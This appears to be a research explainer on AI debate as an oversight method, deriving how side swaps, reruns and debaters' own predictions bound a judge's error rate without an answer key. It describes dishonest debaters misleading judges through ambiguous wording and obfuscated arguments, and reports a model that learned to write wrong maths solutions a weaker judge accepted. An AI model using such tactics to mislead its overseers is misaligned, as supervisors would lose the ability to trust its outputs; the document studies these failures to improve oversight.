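# Side-swapping and self-play consistency as signals of AI debate failure

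## What is AI debate, and why can its failures go unnoticed?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks one of the answers. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. It is mainly used in training, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward that the debaters learn from. A mistaken verdict therefore rewards a debater for misleading the judge, which makes it more likely to do so again. Such mistakes are hard to spot because debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Supervisors have only the verdicts to go on, so they need to know how much they can infer from them about the judge's errors.

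### How the game works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in which two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following instructions to pick, for example, whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum. If one debater wins with probability p, the other wins with probability 1 − p, and each plays to raise its own chance.

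The two debaters are normally copies of one model, an arrangement that researchers call self-play. This keeps them evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. After training, the system can answer without running a debate. Researchers hope that training against an opponent has already shaped the answer.

The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend an entire false story, while the opponent only has to find one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others, but they had a theorem that made it plausible. Suppose the judge can do only quick checks, meaning anything a polynomial-time algorithm can do. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, the ones with easily checked solutions,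 by inspecting answers directly. The judge can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in any game of reasonable length, by watching perfect debaters. However, the theorem relies on the important assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debate experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, gives a toy example in which two debaters disagree about how many primes there are up to 20. The honest debater says eight and the dishonest one says nine. To support nine, the dishonest debater claims that five of them are no larger than 10. The honest debater objects that there are only four, and the debate moves to that smaller dispute. The dishonest debater then claims that two primes lie between 5 and 10. Because "between" is ambiguous, the honest debater asks whether 5 counts, and the dishonest debater says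 no. (A yes would have made the claim true, but 5 would then have been counted twice, making the total wrong.) The honest debater objects that only one prime lies in that range. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10, sees that 7 is the only prime, and gives the honest debater the win on the original question too.

The judge never counted the primes up to 20. This saves little work with 20 numbers, but Irving and colleagues described the same halving trick for ranges too large for anyone to count. For example, 100 halvings reduce 2^100 numbers to one. The trick works only if the honest debater knows, at every split, which half contains the lie.

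### Why nobody can simply measure the error rate

The error rate of a debate set-up is the share of debates in which the judge picks the wrong answer. Computing it requires the ground truth, meaning the correct answers from some source other than the debate. Such a source is easy to find for primes up to 20. None exists for the questions that debate is meant for, and if one did, there would be little reason to hold the debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own experiment at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they write that anyone who had the correct answers would train on them directly.

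In that experiment, the researchers trained a model on competition-style maths problems with a weaker model as the judge, and used the answer key only to measure accuracy. In one version, the model had no opponent and the judge accepted or rejected its solutions. The reward from the judge kept rising throughout training, but the share of correct solutions rose at first and then fell, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Anyone watching only the reward would have missed the decline. Adding an opponent that criticised each solution held this off, but only once the researchers had capped the length of the critiques. In early runs without a cap, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length, which shows that debaters can fool a judge too.

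Researchers test debate on questions whose answers they know, such as maths problems with known solutions or questions about a text that only the debaters can read. But the error rate on these questions may differ from the rate on questions without known answers, which is the one that matters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a plain-language post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest treating a more powerful model's verdicts as the truth for tasks with no crisp answer. This seems fine for experiments on older models, but it can't be done for the most capable model because no stronger one exists.

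Irving and colleagues noted that an observer can see only some of the ways debate can fail. When a question is too hard, a debater should say so and win by showing that nobody could settle it. If debaters plead ignorance constantly, people will notice that debate has become useless. But if a debater answers confidently when it should have pleaded ignorance, and its opponent cannot expose this, the debate looks like an ordinary win.

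### Obfuscated arguments

In the OpenAI experiments, Barnes and colleagues found a way for this to happen that was particularly hard to prevent. They used people in place of AI systems and took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, confusing problems. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide.

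Dishonest debaters first dodged awkward questions, so the team made each debate narrow to a single disputed claim. The dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words, changing their meaning from one round to the next. The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent that has not seen the later rounds.

One trick still worked after both repairs. Barnes played both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. As the honest debater, Barnes was confident that, ignoring friction, the water must squirt equally far from each pipe, because otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest argument used Bernoulli's principle, that faster-flowing fluid has lower pressure, to conclude that one pipe squirts farther. In the honest role, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where the error was.

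In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the trick was general and named it the obfuscated arguments problem. An obfuscated argument reaches a false conclusion through so many plausible steps that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the flawed one. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

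For a simple example in logic, suppose the debater must defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about equally likely to be true or false, then asserts both A and "if A then F", which together imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. It is "if A then F" when A is true, and A itself when A is false, because logicians count any if-statement with a false condition as true. Someone who is unsure about A therefore can't tell which assertion is false. The debater then splits each assertion into two steps in the same way, using a new statement that is certain to be true if the assertion is true and equally likely to be true or false if it is not. This gives four steps, exactly one of them false. After d rounds there are 2^d steps, still with only one false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it after ten rounds,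 and less than a one in a million chance after twenty.

The honest opponent can be certain that F is false and still be unable to find the error, so they can only say that one of the 1,024 steps must be wrong. A dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is sound, and a judge who checks a handful of steps will find them all correct in both cases. If the judge accepts any argument that nobody has refuted, obfuscated lies win, but if the judge accepts "it must be wrong somewhere" as a refutation, long honest arguments lose.

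Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. A standard test proves that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater picks some X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above X. Anyone who trusts the test knows that at least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably say which one would be able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano concede that this example would probably not defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard, whereas the honest debater had no comparable explanation for the physics arguments.

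The 2018 theorem does not help the honest side, because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could find the false step. An ordinary debater has to check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a June 2024 post on the theory of debate, explains that this eliminates the reduction in work that made it attractive to focus on one claim.

Later theoretical work has partly solved this problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol that works whenever the conclusion does not depend on a few individual steps. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it. If a debater says that two thirds of them do when the claim is false, the debater must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so an opponent who samples one of the supposed supporters catches a lie about a quarter of the time. If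 the debater instead says that 50 of the 99 support it, one misreported paper is enough to change the result, and the opponent may have to check all 50. The protocol makes a debater lose for relying on an argument that fragile. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better while it treats human judgement as a black box. Long arguments in which every step has to hold, the kind that worried Barnes and Christiano, still take about as much work to check as they did in 2020.

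### What two verdicts can prove

An observer can catch some other mistakes without an answer key by repeating debates and comparing the results. One sign of a mistake is that a debater wins with either answer, which can be tested with a side swap, a repeat of the debate with the assigned answers exchanged. Another is that the verdict changes when the debate is repeated with nothing different but chance. Different judges may also disagree about the same debate. Irving and colleagues suggested playing each debate twice, with the speaking order reversed the second time, but they did so to cancel out the advantage of speaking first or last, not to find errors.

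These signals rely on the assumption that exactly one of the two answers is right. The original game did not require this, since debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues considered it a strength that the game forces nobody to lie. Experimenters often design debates to meet this assumption. For example, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) wrote one true and one false statement on each of 100 subtopics in science and technology and assigned them to two copies of the same model. A debate over whether a single solution is correct, as in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, meets the assumption automatically because the solution is either correct or incorrect.

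If two debates on the same question end in verdicts for opposite answers, one of the verdicts is wrong. This is true however good the judge is, whatever the debaters said, and whether or not the first debate influenced the second. The disagreement does not show which verdict is wrong. If the verdicts match, they are either both right or both wrong, and the match does not show which. For example, if 100 questions are each debated twice and the verdicts differ on 20 questions, exactly 20 of the 40 verdicts on those questions are wrong. Anywhere from none to all of the other 160 verdicts could also be wrong.

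The answer the judge favours is what matters here, regardless of which debater defended it. If a debater wins, swaps sides and wins again, it has persuaded the judge to endorse both answers, and the judge was wrong one of those times.

This assumption sometimes fails with real questions because both answers can be wrong, which makes every verdict an error. For example, two debaters might argue over whether a melting ice cube raises or lowers the water when the level actually stays the same. Opposite verdicts still prove that at least one verdict was wrong, but they don't reveal that both were. Matching verdicts are worse, because both are wrong but their agreement looks reassuring. One solution is to ask which answer is better, as Barnes and Christiano came to do, since a sentence such as "The King of France is bald" is awkward to call either true or false. An error is then a vote for the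 worse answer, so opposite verdicts again show that exactly one is wrong, unless the answers tie. However, a judge who makes no errors by this standard may still have endorsed only false answers.

A question with no determinate answer causes the opposite problem, because two conflicting verdicts on it may involve no error. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study this in rating tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic, where the answer can depend on cultural context. When raters find both "yes" and "no" reasonable but have to choose one, they can disagree without anyone making a mistake. An auditor who counted these disagreements as errors would overstate the error rate.

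Faulty questions get into careful experiments too. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), questions with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong answer account for 13% of the judges' mistakes in debates. Barnes and colleagues had a similar problem with several promising physics questions when they wrote the dishonest argument and found it pretty reasonable.

Some of this screening can be done without an answer key. Barnes and Christiano let debaters ask about the wording of a problem, and the person who answered knew no more physics than the judge and never saw the debate. Guerdan and colleagues propose letting raters mark every option they find reasonable. A debate judge allowed to do this could mark both answers, and an auditor could set those questions aside before counting clashes as errors. This might also remove some questions that are hard but not vague.

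## What does it show when a debater wins with either answer?

Suppose debater X defends the true answer to a question and debater Y defends the false one, and then they swap sides. Either the same answer wins both debates or the same debater does. Only the second result reveals a mistake, because one of that debater's wins must have been for the false answer. Counting how often this happens gives a minimum for the error rate.

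### Counting the errors

A side swap has four possible outcomes. If the true answer wins both debates, the judge has made no mistakes. If the false answer wins both, the judge has made two mistakes. If X or Y wins both, the judge has made exactly one mistake, because each debater defended the false answer once.

Let s be the share of questions on which the same debater wins both debates, and c the share on which the false answer wins both. A hundred questions produce 200 verdicts, with one error for each question in s and two for each question in c. The error rate e over all debates is therefore

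e = s/2 + c

An observer can count s without an answer key but cannot count c, since matching verdicts may be right or wrong. The observer can conclude only that c is at most 1 − s, the share of questions that remain. The error rate is therefore between s/2 and 1 − s/2.

For example, suppose X wins both debates on 20 of 100 questions and Y wins both on another 10. Then s is 0.3, and 30 of the 200 verdicts (15%) are certainly wrong. On the other 70 questions, the same answer won twice. If that answer was false on 5 of them, the total error rate is 20%, and if it was false on 40, the rate is 55%. The observer sees the same wins and losses in both cases.

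Whether a mistake adds to s or to c depends on its cause. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) examines every debate in which a human judge picked the wrong answer to a question about a short story. In 67% of them, the debater with the true answer used the evidence badly, usually by choosing poor quotes. If the opponent is better at choosing quotes, a side swap will tend to expose such mistakes, because the better debater wins from both sides. In 26% of the debates, quotes could hardly establish the true answer, and in 14% the story only implied it. (The categories overlap.) These difficulties remain no matter who defends the true answer, so the false answer will tend to win both times and the swap won't reveal the mistake.

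### Separating side from speaking order

A side swap shows that the judge made a mistake, but two debates are too few to show why. Imagine a judge who always picks whoever speaks first. If X speaks first in both debates, X wins both and looks very persuasive. If the defender of answer A speaks first in both, A wins both and the judge looks consistent, despite having weighed nothing. The observer needs four debates per question to tell these explanations apart:

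| Speaks first | Speaks second |
|---|---|
| X for answer A | Y for answer B |
| Y for answer B | X for answer A |
| X for answer B | Y for answer A |
| Y for answer A | X for answer B |

If X wins all four, the judge is responding to something about X. If the first speaker wins all four, the judge is responding to the order. If A wins all four, the judge is responding to A or to the case for it, and may be right or wrong. Real results will usually be mixed, so an observer would compare the win rates of each debater, speaking position and answer over many questions.

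The four verdicts also set a minimum error rate, whatever the causes. If they split two against two, exactly two are wrong; if they split three against one, one or three are wrong; and if all four agree, none or all of them are wrong. The total number of minority verdicts is therefore the smallest possible number of errors.

Khan and colleagues needed only two debates to get four verdicts. Their debaters wrote simultaneously in each round, so no speech depended on who came first, and the judge could be shown each transcript twice, with the debaters' order swapped the second time. This doesn't work if the second speaker can reply to what the first has just said, because reversing the order would change the speeches. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study that predates Kenton and Janzer's training experiment, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024)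 generated new debates for the reversed order.

### Why self-play does not provide this signal

In self-play, swapping the answers gives each copy of the model the position an identical copy held before, so the second debate is another run of the first, perhaps with the speaking order changed. If "X" wins both, the verdict has only changed between two runs. The formula still holds, but the result is not evidence that the debater can win with either answer. A model might be able to persuade the judge of any falsehood against an ordinary opponent and still win only half its debates against itself.

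To find such a debater, researchers need cross-play, meaning debates between different models or differently trained versions of one model. Khan and colleagues ran a cross-play tournament with 20 debaters made from four language models. For some of the debaters, one model wrote 16 versions of each argument and another picked the most persuasive. The debaters played 40 matches on 291 questions about science-fiction stories that only they, and not the judge, could read. Since some answers are easier to defend than others, each pair of debaters swapped answers and debated again, and the researchers averaged the two win rates.

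The average does not reveal s, because it does not show whether a debater's wins fell on the same questions, but a lopsided average does set a minimum error rate. In the most lopsided match, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, a version of Claude 2.1 that revised its arguments after criticism beat plain GPT-3.5-Turbo 86.5% of the time. In 1,000 such debates, Claude would defend the true answer in 500 and win 865. Even if it won all 500, its other 365 wins would be for the false answer, so at least 36.5% of the verdicts were wrong. In general, if a debater defends the true answer half the time and wins a share w of its debates, the error rate is at least the distance between w and one half.

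Ranking judges by this floor would be a mistake. When Khan and colleagues gave the transcripts of that match to other judges, Claude's win rate was 78.7% with Claude 2.1 as the judge and 70.5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Those rates give floors of 28.7% and 20.5%, both lower than GPT-4-Turbo's, but GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate of the three judges on self-play debates. Its floor is probably higher because a capable judge is more sensitive to good arguing, which spreads the debaters' win rates further apart. A judge who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time but would have a floor of zero, because every debater would win about 50% of the time.

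Evenly matched debaters produce the same problem. Two of the strongest versions of GPT-4-Turbo split their match 50.5% to 49.5%, so the minimum share of wrong verdicts is half a percent. That result could come from a judge who was nearly always right, or from one who let each debater win from both sides on about half the questions, making half the verdicts wrong. Only the paired results could show which happened.

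Another limitation of cross-play is that its errors matter less than those in self-play, which debate training normally uses. An error rate that comes from a strong debater overwhelming a weak one may not carry over to evenly matched debaters. Khan and colleagues used cross-play to measure persuasiveness and self-play to measure accuracy.

### Consultancy as a test of persuasion

Consultancy has no opponent, so it avoids the problem of uneven opponents. One AI system, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it. If researchers run it once for each answer, they can see directly whether the judge will accept both. The formula is the same, except that s now counts the questions on which the judge either agrees with the consultant both times or disagrees both times. If the judge agrees both times, the consultant was persuasive whether or not its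 answer was true, while disagreeing both times is also a mistake because the judge rejected the true answer once.

Averages give a floor on the judge's error rate here too. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found that an untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. The consultant was defending the true answer only half the time, so at least 22% of the verdicts were wrong. They also note that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which implies an error rate above 40%. Khan and colleagues used the answer key to measure accuracy directly and reported 54% for AI judges facing their most persuasive consultants. That is an error rate of 46%, so the floor accounts for most of the errors.

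This sign of error can also disappear while the errors remain. To make a judge less inclined to agree, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgments of earlier debates and consultancies. They then trained a small model to persuade this judge as a consultant. At the start of that training, the judge agreed with the consultant 36% of the time, which implies that at least 14% of its verdicts were wrong. By the end it agreed about half the time, which no longer implied any errors. Judged by its agreement rate alone, the judge had gone from biased to balanced, but its accuracy had not improved, and it was right only 68% of the time across the whole training run.

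Another of their results gives a rough minimum for how often this judge contradicted itself. For each question, the researchers averaged the judge's confidence across the two consultancies, one for each answer, and took the answer with the higher average. Accuracy rose from 68% to 72%. Averaging can only help on questions where the two verdicts differed, because if both verdicts were for the same answer, the average is too. When they differed, exactly one was wrong, so averaging could correct at most one verdict per question. For 100 questions, the improvement is equivalent to correcting 8 of 200 verdicts, so the judge must have contradicted itself on at least 8 questions. The true number could be much higher, since averaging may also have settled some disagreements the wrong way.

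How well a consultant does with each answer depends a lot on who is arguing. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges answered questions about stories they could not read, and human consultants defending a false answer deceived them 40% of the time. GPT-4 was much worse at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the false answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the true one. The researchers suggest that bad lies gave GPT-4 away, while judges who had not caught it lying could still doubt it. Most of the judges' mistakes with GPT-4 therefore came from disbelieving the truth, and a test for persuasive lies alone would have missed them.

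In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that defend the answer they would have chosen themselves. These consultants chose correctly on 88% of questions about a text, 84% of questions without one and 71% of questions with images. The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. This comparison is similar to a side swap, but the correct and incorrect answers come from different questions, and the questions a consultant gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. When the researchers added an opponent, the judges became much better at spotting wrong choices and somewhat worse at recognising correct ones.

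### What the experiments published

Several of these studies collected the pairs of verdicts needed to calculate s but published only averages. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* did not set out to collect such pairs, since it assigned human debaters to sides at random and planned no swaps. Its judges were right in 84% of 154 debates, compared with 74% of 96 consultancies. The other 16% of debate verdicts were wrong, but this does not show whether the losing debaters would have won from the other side.

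Khan and colleagues planned the swaps and had a good reason to average across them. They wanted a measure of persuasiveness that needs no answer key, and the average win rate provides one. They measured judge accuracy in self-play, where, with the strongest debaters, GPT-4-Turbo chose the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Without a debate to read, GPT-4-Turbo was right 48% of the time and human judges 60%.

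Kenton and colleagues ran a larger study in 2024, with nine sets of questions covering reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. Their consultant argued for both answers to every question, and they ran most of their debates twice, with the order of the answers switched. Before calculating error bars, they took the mean of the two results for each question. That mean is 1 if the judge was right twice, 0 if wrong twice and one half if the two verdicts differed. For the consultancies, the share of halves equals s. For the debates, which were between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, it shows how often the verdict changed when the debate was rerun with the answers switched. But the published accuracies average all three values together, so an accuracy of 75% could mean that the verdicts differed on half the questions or on none.

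Arnesen and colleagues trained a model to win debates against copies of itself, then had its successive versions debate one another. They held each debate twice with the sides flipped, and the winner of each question was the debater whose answers the judge had more confidence in on average. The fully trained model beat the version from before this training on 82.5% of questions. The earlier argument requires the share of debates won, not questions, so this result doesn't put a floor of 32.5% on the judge's error rate. For example, suppose the judge is 90% confident in X's answer when X defends the truth, and 20% confident in it when X defends the falsehood. X's average is 55%, so X wins the question, even though the judge picked the true answer both times. A debater can therefore win most questions under this rule without the judge making any mistakes.

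More recent experiments depart further from the side swap. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with consultancy on disputed factual claims. Debate led to higher accuracy for all five types of judge, reaching 78.5% when AI judges imitated particular people and the debaters knew whom the judges were imitating. These accuracy figures are also averages. Carro and colleagues split their results by what the judge believed beforehand. About half their judges started with the correct belief and half with an incorrect one, and the researchers counted how many changed their minds in each direction. This separates the judges that debate corrected from those it misled, but the debaters were copies of one model, so there was no stronger debater whose effect a swap could isolate.

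*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a procedure that has no sides to swap. One model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic decides for itself whether to agree. Both can win or lose. Compared with consultancy, the critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, mainly by cutting the rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognising correct solutions, and adding it did not change the judge's performance. An auditor could force the critic to take the opposite view, but this would test a different procedure, in which models defend claims they reject.

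### Is it enough that the true side wins more often?

The experiments offer some reassurance that true answers have an advantage in debate. Khan and colleagues rated each debater separately on defending true and false answers, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Every model did better with the true answer, and the advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage for the true side with all five of their debaters, although it did not clearly grow with skill on questions without an accompanying text.

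When debaters take both sides equally often, the true side's overall win rate equals the judge's accuracy, since every win for the false side is an error. If the true side wins 76% of debates, training on the verdicts will reward the truth about three times as often as falsehood. But the win rate doesn't show which questions the other 24% come from. They may all come from questions with clashing verdicts, with s at 0.48 and c at zero, and an observer could then set aside the clashes and trust every remaining verdict. Or they may all come from questions on which the false answer won twice, with s at zero and c at 0.24, and the observer would then have no reason to suspect any particular verdict.

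The true side's advantage may also depend on debaters' reluctance to defend false answers. Khan and colleagues found that models assigned a false answer often conceded, even when instructed not to, probably because their training had rewarded honesty. Each concession gives the judge the correct answer. The researchers note that if a model always conceded on the false side, accuracy would reach 100%, but the procedure would be useless for questions whose answers the model did not know. To make concessions rarer, they chose plausible false answers and revised their prompts. A debater trained to win might stop conceding, and the true side would then lose this part of its advantage.

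What the judge already knows also matters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which a single AI model talked with people and tried to persuade them of true or false claims. When people had little confidence in their initial answer, the models were equally persuasive arguing for the truth or against it. Falsehoods did relatively worse only with people who were already confident in the truth. This setup resembles consultancy more than debate, and an opponent might have helped people judge the claims. But if the pattern holds for debate, the true side's average advantage could come mostly from questions that the judge could nearly have answered alone. On the questions that debate is meant for, a persuasive debater might then win with either answer.

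### What the debaters expect

A related check uses the debaters' own estimates of their chances of winning. Suppose X's estimate is a and Y's is b. Debate is zero-sum, so if X's true chance is p, Y's is 1 − p. X has then overstated its chance by a − p and Y by b − (1 − p), and these add up to a + b − 1, whatever p is. So if the estimates sum to more than 1, at least one debater is overconfident, and the excess is their combined overstatement.

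*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) applied this check to 60 debates between ten language models on six policy motions. After each of three speeches, the models privately stated their chance of winning. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches, which they wrote without seeing the opponent's case, and rose to 83.3% by the end, so the two sides' final predictions added up to about 167% on average. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chance at 75% or more.

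The models were also overconfident when they debated copies of themselves. Their average predicted chance of winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2% in these debates, and it still rose from 50.0% to 57.1% when the researchers told them that their chance was exactly 50%. Comparing each prediction with 50% can be unfair to a debater with the easier side. The side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time, so a prediction of 70% from that side could be reasonable. The sum of the two debaters' predictions avoids this problem because it should be 100% whichever side is easier.

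Predictions that sum to 100% can still be inaccurate. If the sides are evenly matched and X predicts 90% while Y predicts 10%, each is off by 40 points.

This check concerns who will win, not who is right. Policy motions usually have no true answer, so a debater that wins from both sides of one may just be good at debating. Prasad and Nguyen could not even establish who had won, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical debates.

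Accurate predictions would be more useful for factual questions. If X correctly expected to beat Y 80% of the time with either answer, the judge would have to be wrong in at least 30% of their debates. But models this overconfident would often predict such wins wrongly, so an observer still has to run both debates.

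## What does it show when a verdict flips between reruns?

When the verdict changes between self-play reruns, the cause may be randomness in the judge's decision, the order in which the judge saw the two sides, or randomness in the debate itself. It can't be that one debater is stronger, because both are copies of the same model. An observer can tell the possible causes apart by choosing what to repeat.

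The simplest test is to give the judge the same transcript again, so that any change in the verdict comes from the judge. Another is to keep the words but swap the order of the two sides. If swapping changes more verdicts than a plain repeat does, the judge is responding to position. Rerunning the whole debate lets the debaters find different arguments, so a flip can come from chance variation in their arguments as well as in the judge's decision.

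When debaters speak in turn, changing their order also changes what they say. *When Order Matters* (2026) makes the same point about group discussions between models. Swapping the order in such a debate therefore also means rerunning it.

### From flip rate to error rate

Suppose that a run on some question ends in the wrong verdict with probability p. Two independent runs disagree if the first is wrong and the second right, or the first right and the second wrong. Each of these has probability p(1 − p), so the question's flip rate is

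2p(1 − p)

The flip rate depends on how evenly the verdicts split, not on which verdict is more common. A question that the judge gets wrong 10% of the time has a flip rate of 18%, and so does one it gets wrong 90% of the time. The flip rate peaks at 50%, when the judge is right half the time. A persuasive falsehood can therefore make a judge look more reliable. If a false argument raises the judge's chance of error from 50% to 90%, the flip rate falls from 50% to 18%.

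Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, estimated a flip rate by running AI judges ten times on each comparison and counting how many of the 45 pairs of runs disagreed. If nine runs favour one answer and one favours the other, 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 20% whether the nine are right or wrong.

For a whole set of questions, let d be the average flip rate and e the average error rate. Averaging 2p − 2p² over the questions gives

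d = 2e − 2 × (average of p²)

An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the average of p² is at least e². This means that d is at most 2e(1 − e), and solving for e gives

(1 − √(1 − 2d))/2 ≤ e ≤ (1 + √(1 − 2d))/2

If d is 0.18, the square root is 0.8 and the error rate is between 10% and 90%. Counting the clashes, as with a side swap, gives almost the same range, 9% to 91%. Assuming that the runs are independent narrows the range more when flips are common. If d is 0.5, counting gives a range of 25% to 75%, but the formula gives exactly 50%, because the judge must have a 50% chance of being wrong on every question. If d is zero, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

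Running each question many times can narrow the range. Suppose d is 0.18 because the verdicts on 36 of 100 questions split evenly, while those on the other 64 never change. Half the verdicts on the 36 questions are wrong, which adds 18 points to the error rate. The judge could be right on all of the other 64 or wrong on all of them, so the total error rate is between 18% and 82%. This range is still wide, mostly because we don't know whether the unchanging verdicts are correct.

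The runs also have to be independent. Some AI services store their answers and reuse them when a request is repeated, which would hide flips. Ayyagari did nothing to prevent this, so he treats the measured flip rates as lower bounds.

### Separating the judge's luck from the debaters'

Rerunning the whole debate can produce a different transcript, and the judge's chance of error may change with it. The debater with the true answer might spot the flaw in the opponent's case in one run and miss it in the next. Let q be the chance that the judge errs on a particular transcript. The average of q over all the debates that the two copies might produce is p, the question's overall chance of error.

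If the observer reruns only the judge, the average flip rate is the average of 2q(1 − q), or 2p − 2 × (average of q²). If the observer reruns the whole debate, it is 2p − 2p². The difference between them is twice the variance of q, so

flip rate for whole debates = flip rate on fixed transcripts + 2 × variance of q

Suppose the honest debater finds the flaw in half the debates, and the judge's error rate, q, is 5% on those debates and 95% on the rest. On any fixed transcript, the flip rate is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095. Differences between transcripts add twice the variance of q, which is 2 × 0.45², or 0.405, so the flip rate for whole debates is 0.5. A researcher who reran only the judge would see a steady judge, although the verdict on this question depends almost entirely on whether the honest debater finds the flaw.

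Measuring both rates takes two debates per question, with the judge reading each twice. If the rates are equal, the judge's chance of error does not depend on which debate took place, but that chance could still be high.

Similar algebra applies to the order in which the judge sees the answers. Let p₁ and p₂ be the judge's chances of error in the two orders. Swapping the order flips the verdict with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). This exceeds the average flip rate on plain repeats by (p₁ − p₂)². A judge who always picks the answer shown first never flips on a repeat, since one of p₁ and p₂ is 0 and the other is 1, but flips every time the order changes.

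### How often judges contradict themselves

Debate researchers have mostly published averages, so most of the available flip rates come from AI judges that compare two finished answers, such as replies from two chatbots. A judge reading a debate may flip its verdict more or less often than these judges do.

Position bias was the first problem researchers noticed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports a strong bias in GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, usually towards the answer shown first. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Shi, Ma and colleagues tested 15 AI judges on 22 tasks, with over 150,000 judgments. They concluded that chance could not explain the bias and that its size varied a lot between judges and tasks.

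Judges also give different verdicts when the prompt stays the same. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models three times each on MT-Bench, where the judge compares two chatbot conversations and picks a winner or calls a tie. The most consistent model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Whenever the three verdicts were not all the same, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagreed, so its flip rate was at least about 26% (two-thirds of 38.7%).

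Those models were choosing their words partly at random, as chatbots normally do. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so every run should in principle be identical. Ayyagari found that four judges from Google and Anthropic still flipped at this setting. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the flip rate was 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The likely causes are small rounding differences that depend on which other requests the computers are processing, though Ayyagari did not test this.

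A judge can give very consistent verdicts across reruns and still depend heavily on the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured both at temperature zero for 17 judges, mostly with their built-in reasoning switched off or limited. It used MT-Bench and JudgeBench, a harder benchmark whose labels reflect objective correctness. The table gives some of the results. Repeatability is agreement between runs on MT-Bench, scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

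| Judge | Repeatability | Order-swap flips, MT-Bench | Order-swap flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |

Of the 17 judges on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B gave the most repeatable verdicts but also had the highest rate of flips when the order of the answers was swapped. It favored one position so consistently that its preference held when the question was repeated.

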